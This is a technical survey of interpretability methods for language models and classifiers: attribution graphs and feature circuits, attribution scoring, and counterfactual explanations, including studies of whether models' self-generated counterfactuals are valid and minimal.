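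Absolute values are reasonable here because the score is mainly used to decide what to keep in the graph, and a strong suppressor belongs in it too. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten. A user has to go back to the signed edges to find out whether a remaining feature supports the output or counts against it.

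### Estimating the effect of removing a feature

Another way to score features is to estimate an intervention directly. Marks and colleagues use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure the model's preference for "are" over "is" with a number m. The effect of a feature is the change in m when its activation on the first input takes the value it has on the second. Measuring this takes one run per feature. Attribution patching estimates it for all features at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

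estimated effect = (∂m/∂a) · (a_second − a_first)

For a single input, the second activation is zero, and the formula estimates the effect of switching the feature off.

The estimate is exact if m changes linearly between the two activations, but it can be far off when the feature is saturated. If the strength of praise in the toy sentiment model were an internal feature, attribution patching would predict that removing it lowers the score by 0.06, when it actually lowers it by 1.99. In Pythia-70M, the estimates were accurate for most nodes but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does. This improved the estimates for those components but takes more computation, because features that feed into one another need separate passes.

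A sparse feature circuit consists of the nodes (features and error terms) whose estimated effects exceed a threshold. To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set each node outside it to that node's average activation and measured how much of the model's original preference remained. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the preference, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to preserve half. These tests left the first layers intact. People can examine only fairly small circuits in detail, and the 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues chose for a case study preserved just 21% of the preference.

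They also used a circuit to repair a classifier that had been trained to identify people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A human reviewer inspected the circuit and switched off the features that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of its outputs that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

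The comparison with neurons depends on which values count as neurons. Marks and colleagues used the entries of the MLP's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the values inside the MLP, just after its non-linear function. On Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which multiplies the change in activation by a gradient computed with LRP-style rules. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. Using it, they reproduced the model's behaviour on the agreement task almost perfectly with about 200 neurons. This matched the sparsity of autoencoder features, but required no autoencoder training and left no error terms to explain. The attention heads keep running in this test, so the 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism. Still, the result weakens the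 case for training a second network before tracing a circuit.

### Comparing scores with measured effects

Ameisen and colleagues checked their influence score by switching off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. Influence predicted the change in the model's output better than the direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect of one on the other was 0.72.

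These experiments held the attention weights constant, as the graph does, so they could not detect effects that work by redirecting attention. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the linear version and to the original model, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers.

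A harder test is to use the scores to steer the model towards a particular answer. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to turn one state capital into another in the answers of Gemma-2-2B, letting the attention weights change freely. They suppressed features from the graph of the original prompt and amplified features from the graph of the target prompt. In one version they chose features that represented the city, the state or the capital, which they identified by running the model on related prompts. In another they took the features with the highest influence until their combined influence matched that of the first set. They ran the same test on questions about which author created a character. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended answer:

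| Features chosen by | State capitals (2,450 pairs) | Authors (90 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| Influence rank | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Chance | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The concept groups had an advantage because their figures use the best of seven combinations for each pair. They also did less well on questions about company founders (41.7%) and painters (18.9%). But the influence ranking still did worse when given more features. When the target was Austin, using about 100 features per swap redirected the answer for 6 of 49 states, while the concept groups redirected it for 40.

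These results are compatible with the earlier correlation of 0.72. The answer to both prompts is a capital, so features for "capital" can have high influence in both graphs, and exchanging them does little to change which capital the model outputs. Changing the answer requires swapping features that distinguish one answer from another, and a feature can have high influence without doing this because influence measures how much it contributes to the current output.

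Other attribution methods also have trouble predicting the effects of internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from the autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small, then scored 116 features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. The three rankings had pairwise correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. To measure actual effects, the paper raised each feature's activation and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". SHAP and integrated gradients correlated with the size of these changes at only 0.28, and none of the three methods predicted their direction.

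Some of this gap may come from the design, since the scores explain the added classifier, the interventions test GPT-2 itself, and the two models may rely on different features. The comparison still shows that agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them has found the causes.

In the same experiment, sentences were edited so that the source of the change in sentiment was known. SHAP's AUROC for identifying the features whose activation changed was 0.79 when the edit added a sentimental clause and 0.52 when it deleted a sentimental word. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen changed feature above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. The suggested explanation for the lower score is that deleting a word causes small changes in many features.

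### Hubs and specific causes

A feature can have high influence because it takes part in almost everything the model writes. Such a hub may not explain why the model chose this output over another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives an example from the Qwen3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it. The graph contains features for "accountant" before the model has written "an".

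These features account for only a small share of the total influence on the output, but switching them off made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. When a model wrongly preferred "a", multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely. Much of the remaining influence probably comes from features that promote articles in general and raise "a" and "an" alike. A contrastive target, such as the logit of "an" minus that of "a", would help because a feature's direct effects on the two articles cancel when they are equal.

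Combining graphs from many prompts makes hubs more prominent. In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) traced the tokens behind each step of a model's reasoning and merged the results over whole datasets. Each node in the merged graph is a token at a particular layer. They ranked the nodes by incoming edges and by PageRank. In several models, the space, the full stop and "the" were among the tokens with the most incoming edges. The full stop and "the" also ranked high by PageRank across different kinds of task.

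To test the PageRank scores, Dai and colleagues set the model's internal values at a given layer to zero wherever a given token occurred. In Qwen3-0.6B, doing this to a top-ten node changed the answer in 58% of cases on average, compared with 38% for nodes ranked 11 to 20. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 28% and 25%. They did not compare these nodes with randomly chosen nodes or equally common tokens, so the effect could come largely from how often these tokens occur. In one case, zeroing "the" at layer 20 made the model continue in Chinese with the same content. That node mattered for producing English text, but it does not explain the model's answer to the question.

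Researchers can also miss hubs if they trace only the features they can already label. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity instead of text. Kendiukhov switched off each of 4,065 features in one layer, measured the effects on later layers, and found about 1.4 million significant edges. Only 72 features had more than 1,000 edges. Eight of the 20 most connected features matched no known biological function, so an earlier study that selected features with clear labels could not have included them.

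### Centrality and faulty reasoning

The shape of an attribution graph may also indicate whether a computation went wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (October 2025) replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and built a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. A separate classifier then used statistics of the graph to predict whether the step was correct. The statistics came in three groups: general measures such as the number of active features, the features' activations and influence scores, and measures of the graph's structure, including degree and betweenness centrality.

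On arithmetic problems, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best method that did not use graphs. On school mathematics problems, it reached 0.70, compared with 0.63. Even on the arithmetic problems, catching 95% of the faulty steps meant also flagging 37% of the correct ones.

Centrality contributed little to this result. Without all the structural measures, the AUROC on arithmetic fell from 0.925 to 0.909. It fell further, to 0.883, without the activations and influence scores. The patterns were also specific to the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on the school problems, below the best method without graphs. One trained on the school problems scored 0.46 on logical expressions, slightly worse than chance.

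These statistics can flag a suspicious step but do not identify its cause. In one case, the researchers found evidence for a cause by intervening on the model. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), but after adding 5 and 9 it multiplied by 7 too early. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added the second 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147.

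### What the graph leaves out

**Attention.** The graph treats attention weights as constants, so, like CP-LRP, it does not explain why the model attended to a position. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", but its graph shows only a direct edge from the earlier "Sally". For many prompts, finding the right position is the main part of the task. In the acronym example, "National" had almost no influence in the graph, possibly because it mainly affected where the model attended.

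Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graph to cover this step. The match between two positions is a product of their vectors, so if each vector is a sum of features, the match is a sum over pairs:

match = Σ_i Σ_j f_i f_j · (v_iᵀ W v_j)

Here i indexes the features at the attending position, j indexes those at the position it attends to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. In the Sally example, features for the name of an aunt or uncle made a large contribution. When Kamath and colleagues removed them from the earlier "Sally" in the matching computation, the model suggested common names for aunts instead.

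This remedy explains each match separately but not how positions compete in the softmax. It also replaces transcoders with autoencoders to keep track of individual heads, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear.

The transcoder's errors appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so no path can be traced back past them. In one graph built with a cross-layer transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error. Unusual inputs are harder to trace. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

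A graph of active features has no node for a feature that something else switched off, so ranking its nodes can't reveal that feature. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress a group of features that lead the model to say it can't answer. Explaining a confident answer about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the suppressed features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

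Several features often have nearly the same function. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Similar features split the influence, so each can rank low even if the group is essential. Researchers therefore group them by hand before interpreting the graph.

Redundancy also makes the effects of single interventions misleading, because a feature or head can contribute a great deal to an output even when removing it alone changes very little. In Geneformer, switching off two related features together had about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and switching off three had 59%. Attention heads can also replace one another. To change Claude's answer in the Sally example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they held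 the other heads' attention constant. They suspect that later heads start attending to the name when earlier ones stop.

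## Finding the smallest edit that changes the output

To find a counterfactual explanation, researchers may only need to change the input and run the model again, though choosing the change is hard. Some methods therefore work even on models whose parameters are secret, whereas switching off an internal feature requires access to the model's activations.

### The original objective

Wachter and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. Given an input x, a model f and a desired output y′, they look for the new input x′ that minimises

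λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far the new input x′ is from the original. The method raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. The model's parameters stay fixed while an optimiser of the kind used to train networks adjusts x′.

The distance d is the sum of the absolute changes in all variables, each divided by the variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. Minimizing d tends to produce solutions that change only a few variables.

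One test of the method used a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. With ordinary squared distance, some solutions required grade averages of 8.4 or −1.6. Others set race to 0.3 or 0.9, although the data use only 0 or 1. The weighted distance left the grade averages unchanged. For race, the search was run once with each permitted value, and the closer solution was kept. One black student with an exam score of 28.0 would have received an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race.

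A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the desired output for it, minimal if it changes no more than is needed, and plausible if it could occur as a real input. The objective rewards validity and minimality, but it can still produce implausible inputs, such as a grade average of −1.6.

### Why gradient descent fails on text

In principle, the same search could adjust the embeddings of a sentence, but the result may not correspond to real words. In the toy sentiment model, the score barely responds to small changes in "superb", so the smallest change that makes the verdict negative lowers the value for "thin" from −1 to just below −1.99. No real word about the plot has a value that low, and if we replace the solution with the nearest real word, the verdict stays positive.

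Wachter and colleagues could try both values of race, but trying every possible text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives about 2 × 10⁴⁰ nine-token sequences. Gradient descent on the embeddings keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can't insert "not", and the distance term doesn't favour grammatical sentences.

Gradient descent can search for counterfactuals for a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as its tokens, because pixel values vary continuously. However, the closest counterfactual is often an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to people but receives a different label. Methods therefore usually restrict the search. Some use a generative model to keep the image realistic, while others replace whole regions with regions from an image of the target class.

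### Masking and refilling words

For text, *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses gradients only to decide where to edit and a language model to generate the new words. MiCE first trains an editor based on the language model T5. It masks the 20–55% of tokens with the largest gradient norms and trains the editor to restore them, given the rest of the text and its label, so the editor learns which words go with which label.

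To explain a prediction, MiCE then searches for an edit:

1. Mask a share of the tokens, starting with those that have the largest gradients.
2. Put the desired label in front of the text and let the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Run the explained model on every candidate.
4. Adjust the masked share by binary search, looking for the smallest share that changes the prediction.
5. If no candidate succeeds, keep the three most promising ones and edit them further, for up to three rounds.

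Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers built on RoBERTa. They measured the size of an edit as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original text.

| Task | Valid edits | Size of edit | Size with random masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| News topics | 99% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Reading comprehension | 92% | 0.33 | 0.44 |

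The gradients clearly help, even though they can miss a saturated word such as "superb" in the toy model. In that model, MiCE would mask "thin" first, find no replacement that changes the output, and have to mask more of the sentence.

MiCE exposed a fault in the film-review classifier by changing the rating at the end of an enthusiastic review from 7/10 to 4/10. The prediction became negative, although the text was still full of praise. To check whether this was a general pattern, Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. Ratings such as "4/10" and "10/10" were among the tokens that MiCE removed most often relative to how common they were.

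They also compared MiCE's edits of 76 reviews with edits people had made to reverse the reviews' sentiment. The edits were of similar size (0.15 for people and 0.18 for MiCE), but MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. Some difference is to be expected, because MiCE's edits were meant to change the classifier's prediction rather than the review's meaning.

The search takes about 15 seconds for a film review, and each round after the first requires 180 runs of the model being explained. It doesn't guarantee a strictly minimal edit, since part of the edit might have been enough to change the output. Users can partly check for this by undoing each change separately and running the model again.

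### Rewriting with a language model

For *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences to produce many kinds of edit. The user specifies the kind with a control code, such as negation, insertion, deletion or a change of quantity, and can mark the place to edit with a blank. Crowd workers judged 76–86% of the results fluent, depending on the dataset.

Polyjuice writes edits without using the model being explained. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, its output becomes an explanation only when the user runs the model on the edits and selects those that change the prediction. This separation also makes it easy to find edits that should change the prediction but don't.

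In one example, a classifier labeled two questions about helping a depressed friend as duplicates. SHAP gave the word "friend" a low score, yet replacing it with "woman" in one question changed the label. The words "in depression" scored high, but replacing them with "suicidal" made no difference. SHAP estimates its scores by masking words, so they don't necessarily predict what happens when a word is replaced with a natural alternative. Thirteen graduate students examined predictions like this one alongside SHAP scores and tried their own edits. They still mispredicted the model's response to surprising edits generated by Polyjuice 45% of the time, which is close to chance.

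Applying the same edit to many texts can show whether its effect is general. Wu and colleagues studied a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They added negations to 895 pairs that the model had correctly labelled neutral. Inserting "not" changed the label to contradiction in about 43% of the cases where that edit applied, while replacing a word like "the" with "no" did so in 93%.

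Current language models can make these edits without special training. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sentence and its true sentiment, and asks for the smallest change that reverses the sentiment. The example in the prompt changes "I love this movie" to "I dislike this movie". Such an edit reverses the meaning for a human reader, but it may not change the output of the model being explained.

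*iFlip* (2026) reports that single requests of this kind often fail to change the label. It instead runs the explained model on each attempt and sends the editor feedback, including the model's confidence and the words with the highest attributions. This gave a better balance of validity and minimality than three competing methods, and stopping as soon as the label changed was important for that result. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the same model makes the prediction, writes the edit and classifies the result, which raises separate questions about how well models explain themselves.

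### Several valid edits, several reasons

Minimality rarely singles out one edit. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive, and that all the following edits make it negative:

| Edit | Words changed | Reason it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "superb" with "dull" | 1 | The model relies on the praise |
| Insert "not" before "superb" | 1 | The model takes negation into account |
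| Replace "acting" with "poster" | 1 | Praise counts only if it concerns something important |
| Add "3/10" at the end | 1 | A rating outweighs the text |
| Swap the two clauses | 4 | The last clause decides |
| Delete "but the acting is superb" | 5 | Without praise, the criticism decides |

Four edits tie for the smallest. They suggest different reasons for the prediction, which could all be correct because a prediction can depend on several things. Swapping the clauses is a longer edit, but it keeps almost the same words, so it reveals a dependence on order that replacing a single word would miss. None of the edits identifies its reason with certainty. The edit with "dull", for example, removes praise and adds criticism, so a user would need to try a neutral word to separate the two effects.

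A single edit doesn't show that the features it leaves unchanged are irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues warn about this in the case of race. A counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depends on race, but the decision may depend on race even if a particular counterfactual leaves it unchanged. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, found by starting the search from different random points. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) argues that the number of examples isn't the only problem. It distinguishes several types of counterfactual explanation, some giving necessary reasons and others sufficient ones, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce just one type.

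### Changing a concept instead of a word

Users may want to know how much service quality affects a restaurant-review classifier's output, whichever words express it. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to rewrite real reviews, changing one aspect and keeping everything else the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unmentioned. In one toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The workers expanded 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Five people then judged every text on each aspect and gave it an overall rating of one to five stars.

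The effect of a concept on one prediction is the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions:

effect = f(review with the new value) − f(original review)

Averaging these differences over many reviews gives the concept's overall effect. When a review's opinion of the food changed from negative to positive, a BERT classifier's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars, compared with a rise of 1.84 stars in the human ratings. For service, the predicted rating rose by 1.42 stars and the human rating by only 0.98, so the classifier gave service too much weight.

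The sizes of the edits clustered around 28% and 77% of the text, so some workers rewrote most of a review. For 99% of the edits, a majority of judges agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value. But the judges checked only the four aspects and the overall rating, so a change in tone or length could also have affected the model.

Abraham and colleagues used the measured effects to test methods that estimate the influence of concepts. A simple baseline did best overall. It finds another real review with the desired aspect values and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. Unlike several of the other methods, the baseline had the advantage of being given the change to estimate.

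Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, compared two ways to replace the human writers. One is to generate the counterfactual by asking a language model to change the concept and hold related concepts fixed. The other is matching, which searches a collection of existing reviews for a suitable substitute. They trained an improved matcher to place a review close to its generated counterfactuals and far from reviews with the wrong changes. The table shows the average error in estimating effects on five models, using one counterfactual or the average of ten:

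| Source of counterfactual | Error with one | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by a trained T5 model | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Generated by ChatGPT, with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Improved matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on aspect values only | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generating counterfactuals was far more accurate than matching, but matching was up to 1,000 times faster. Averaging several counterfactuals helped every method, which is another reason to use a set.

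Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum requirement for faithfulness. A method should rank one concept above another only if the first has the larger effect. They prove that their approximate counterfactuals meet this requirement on average, whereas an explanation based only on observed correlations can fail it because of a hidden common cause. The proof assumes that the approximations give the same average prediction as true interventions, which would not hold for a poor editor.

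Their ranking of generation above matching did not hold in a later test. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) created longer texts from an explicit causal model. In their data on job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. GPT-4o writes each text from the values of these concepts, with a fixed persona and template. To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again.

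Measured against this reference, generated counterfactuals had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matcher. That matcher compares texts by the internal vectors of a classifier trained on the same task. A similar matcher had an error of 0.66 on CEBaB, no better than picking a review at random.

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate human editors, who wrote its reference texts. The two benchmarks also measure different things. Changing "he" to "she" in an application tests whether the model responds to stated gender. Changing gender and letting education and experience change as a result tests what the model would have predicted if the applicant's life had gone differently. The second result depends on the assumed causal model, which Toker and colleagues do not present as a true description of the labour market.

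### Keeping the sampling noise fixed

Unlike a classifier, a language model that samples its next token can give different outputs for the same text, so a different answer to an edited prompt may be due to chance. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) distinguish an intervention, which changes the model or its input and draws a new sample, from a strict counterfactual, which makes the same change but keeps the randomness of the original sample.

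They separate this randomness from the rest of the computation by writing the choice of token as

next token = the token with the largest (logit + noise)

If the noise values come from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this formula picks tokens with exactly the softmax probabilities.

Suppose a model chooses between "barking", with a logit of 2.0, and "running", with 1.5. Noise of 0.1 and 0.4 is added to these logits, so "barking" wins by 2.1 to 1.9. An edit to the prompt lowers the logit of "barking" to 1.6. With the same noise, "running" now wins by 1.9 to 1.7, so the edit caused the change. With new noise, the model would have chosen "running" 38% of the time even without the edit.

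The noise behind an existing text is unknown, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise values that would have produced that text. At each position, they draw a total score for the token that appeared and lower totals for all the others, then subtract the logits to get the noise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise of this kind to control how closely a newly generated text resembles a reference text.

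Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to look for side effects of editing a model. One existing technique edits a few parameters to change a single fact, such as the model's location for the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They had GPT2-XL continue the openings of random Wikipedia sentences, then generated the counterfactual continuations with the edited model and the same noise. An ideal edit would have left these sentences unchanged, but typically 10–15% of the text differed. The technique was still the most precise of those they tested.

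For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome. Some also changed other details. One moved the museum's founding from 1308 to 1108 and made its founder a pope. Because each token influences the next, a small difference early in a text can grow.

Strict counterfactuals depend on an assumption that no experiment on the model can test. Two sampling procedures can give identical probabilities before and after every intervention and still produce different counterfactuals for a given text. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice. Toker and colleagues avoid the problem by having GPT-4o always choose the most likely token, which leaves no sampling noise.

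### Counterfactuals without support in the data

A valid edit can also move the input into a region where the training data doesn't support the model's prediction. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot et al., 2019) demonstrates this with a simple two-class dataset and a classifier that is 98% accurate. Within the region of one class, the classifier assigns a small pocket to the other class, although the pocket contains no training examples of that other class. A search for the nearest counterfactual can end up in this pocket.

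One study defines a counterfactual as justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same predicted class without crossing a decision boundary. To test for unjustified ones, the researchers sampled many points around an input, linked neighbouring points that received the same label, and checked whether each linked group reached such a training example. The risk of generating unjustified counterfactuals was high for several datasets, and most of the methods they tested did not distinguish between the two kinds.

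The test for whether a counterfactual is justified works for low-dimensional numerical tables, but it relies on continuous paths between inputs, which text doesn't have. Fluency checks such as those in MiCE and Polyjuice remove some strange inputs, but a fluent sentence can still be unlike anything in the training data. An unjustified counterfactual still accurately describes the model, so it can help a developer find errors, but it is useless to a patient or a loan applicant, who needs a reason based on real cases.

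### From a changed input to a changed life

Even a justified counterfactual can be bad advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that such explanations assume that a change in the input corresponds to something a person can do, that the change matters only for this decision, and that the model will stay the same.

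The loan applicant who needed a higher income may have to change jobs to earn more, which could lower the score for length of employment. By the time the applicant earns enough, the bank may have replaced the model. The distance measure can also mislead, because a variable that differs widely between people isn't necessarily easy for one person to change.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat the variables as independent. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors without a causal model. When a counterfactual is meant as advice, they suggest changing related variables together, such as income and career. The bank could then run its model on the applicant's whole expected situation, with the higher salary and shorter time in the job, before recommending the change. This would test the advice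 against the current model, but the applicant would still need the bank to commit to honouring the result later.

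## Counterfactual explanations that language models give of themselves

A user can ask a chat model how the input would have to differ for its answer to change, instead of searching for such an input. Suppose a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have made the risk low, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. This reply is a self-generated counterfactual explanation, a claim about the model's own behaviour that anyone can test by running the model on the edited input.

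### Why the test needs a fresh context

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested such explanations in three steps:

1. Give the model an input and record its answer.
2. Ask the model to revise the input so that its answer would be a different one, which the request specifies.
3. Give the model the revised input as a new task and compare its answer with the target.

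In one example, Llama 3.1 70B solved a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. The box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total, which gives 16 pounds. When the researchers asked for a version with the answer 25, the model changed the first amount to 3 pounds, which gives 22. The correct change was to 3.5 pounds. When the model solved its own version in a fresh context, it answered 26, which was neither the correct answer nor the target.

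The third step needs a fresh context because only that shows what the model will do when someone submits the edited input on its own. The original conversation contains both the first answer and the target, and the model may just repeat the target. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that, on school mathematics problems, the validity of Gemma 2 27B's edits was 6% in a fresh context and 85% with the earlier turns included. For Mistral Small 24B, it was 0% and 86%. The earlier turns can also lower validity. On film reviews, including them reduced it from 92% to 54% for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

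### Valid edits are rarely minimal

Checking validity takes one run of the model, but checking minimality requires knowing the smallest edit that would have worked. For ordinary text, nobody can find that edit with certainty. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by using tables small enough to enumerate completely:

- **Income:** whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 combinations).
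- **House prices:** whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations).
- **Heart disease:** whether a patient has it, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations).

Mayne and colleagues ran seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on every combination of input values. This gave them a complete map of where each model's answer changes. They compared each edit only with the model's own predictions, so it didn't matter what the models knew about real incomes or house prices.

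To measure the size of an edit, they divided the change in each variable by that variable's full range and averaged the results. Shrinking a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet, for example, changes the area by 500/9,500 = 0.053. The other three variables stay the same, so the distance is 0.013. The measure of minimality is then

excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest valid edit

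An excess distance of 0 means that no smaller edit would have worked, and a value of 1 would mean that the edit overshot by the full span of the dataset.

Each model explained every prediction twice, in separate conversations. One request only asked for an edit that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to calculate the distance. The table shows averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated only for valid edits:

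| Task | Valid edits, any size | Valid edits, smallest requested | Excess distance, any size | Excess distance, smallest requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Across all tasks, models found an exact minimal counterfactual in 2.9% of cases with the first request and 14.9% with the second. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

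When the size of the edit was not limited, the models often made extreme edits. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Such an edit is valid but reveals almost nothing about where the model's decision boundary is. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually made one too small to change their answer. The low excess distances in the last column are partly a selection effect, because a very small edit only works if the original input was already close to the boundary.

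An invalid edit is more harmful than an oversized one because it would lead the doctor in the example to believe that a blood pressure of 110 changes the prediction, when the model would still predict high risk.

The trade-off between validity and minimality also appeared when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token. For Llama 3.3 70B, it persisted with three other distance measures and with twenty rewordings of each request.

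### Why models miss the nearest edit

One possible cause is that the model has no stable boundary. To test this, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and ran Llama 3.3 70B on all of them. Its predictions changed with the wording only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every rewording.

Another possible reason for the failure is that models can't calculate the distance. In a multiple-choice test, they had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one. Models without a reasoning phase were right 58–72% of the time, so difficulty calculating distance may contribute to their failure. But the two DeepSeek-R1 models scored about 99% and 100%, o3 scored 100%, and all three still failed at the main task.

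That leaves self-prediction, a model's ability to predict its own answer to an input without being run on it. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 70B on the house-price task. The model compared the sizes of possible edits correctly, but it reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general and never considered whether its own answer would change. They then gave it a six-step plan that required it to explicitly predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033. Many of the predictions they looked at were wrong.

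Mayne and colleagues suggest that models lack this skill because standard training never rewards them for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation. The evidence that poor self-prediction causes the failure comes mainly from one model and a few traces, and written reasoning may not reflect everything the model computes. Still, the failure is striking because a simple program that queried the model on all 1,600 houses would find the nearest edit every time.

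### Easier tasks and larger models

Other studies report much higher validity, at least on some tasks. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three small models to change as few words as possible in excerpts from film reviews and in the titles of food recalls, which fell into six classes, such as biological hazards and allergens.

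| Study | Task | Valid edits, by model | Measure of edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randl and colleagues | Film reviews | 39%, 94%, 95% | Similarity to the original |
| Randl and colleagues | Food recalls | 11%, 29%, 41% | Similarity to the original |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Film reviews | 42–99% | Edit distance |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | School mathematics | 0–13% | Edit distance |

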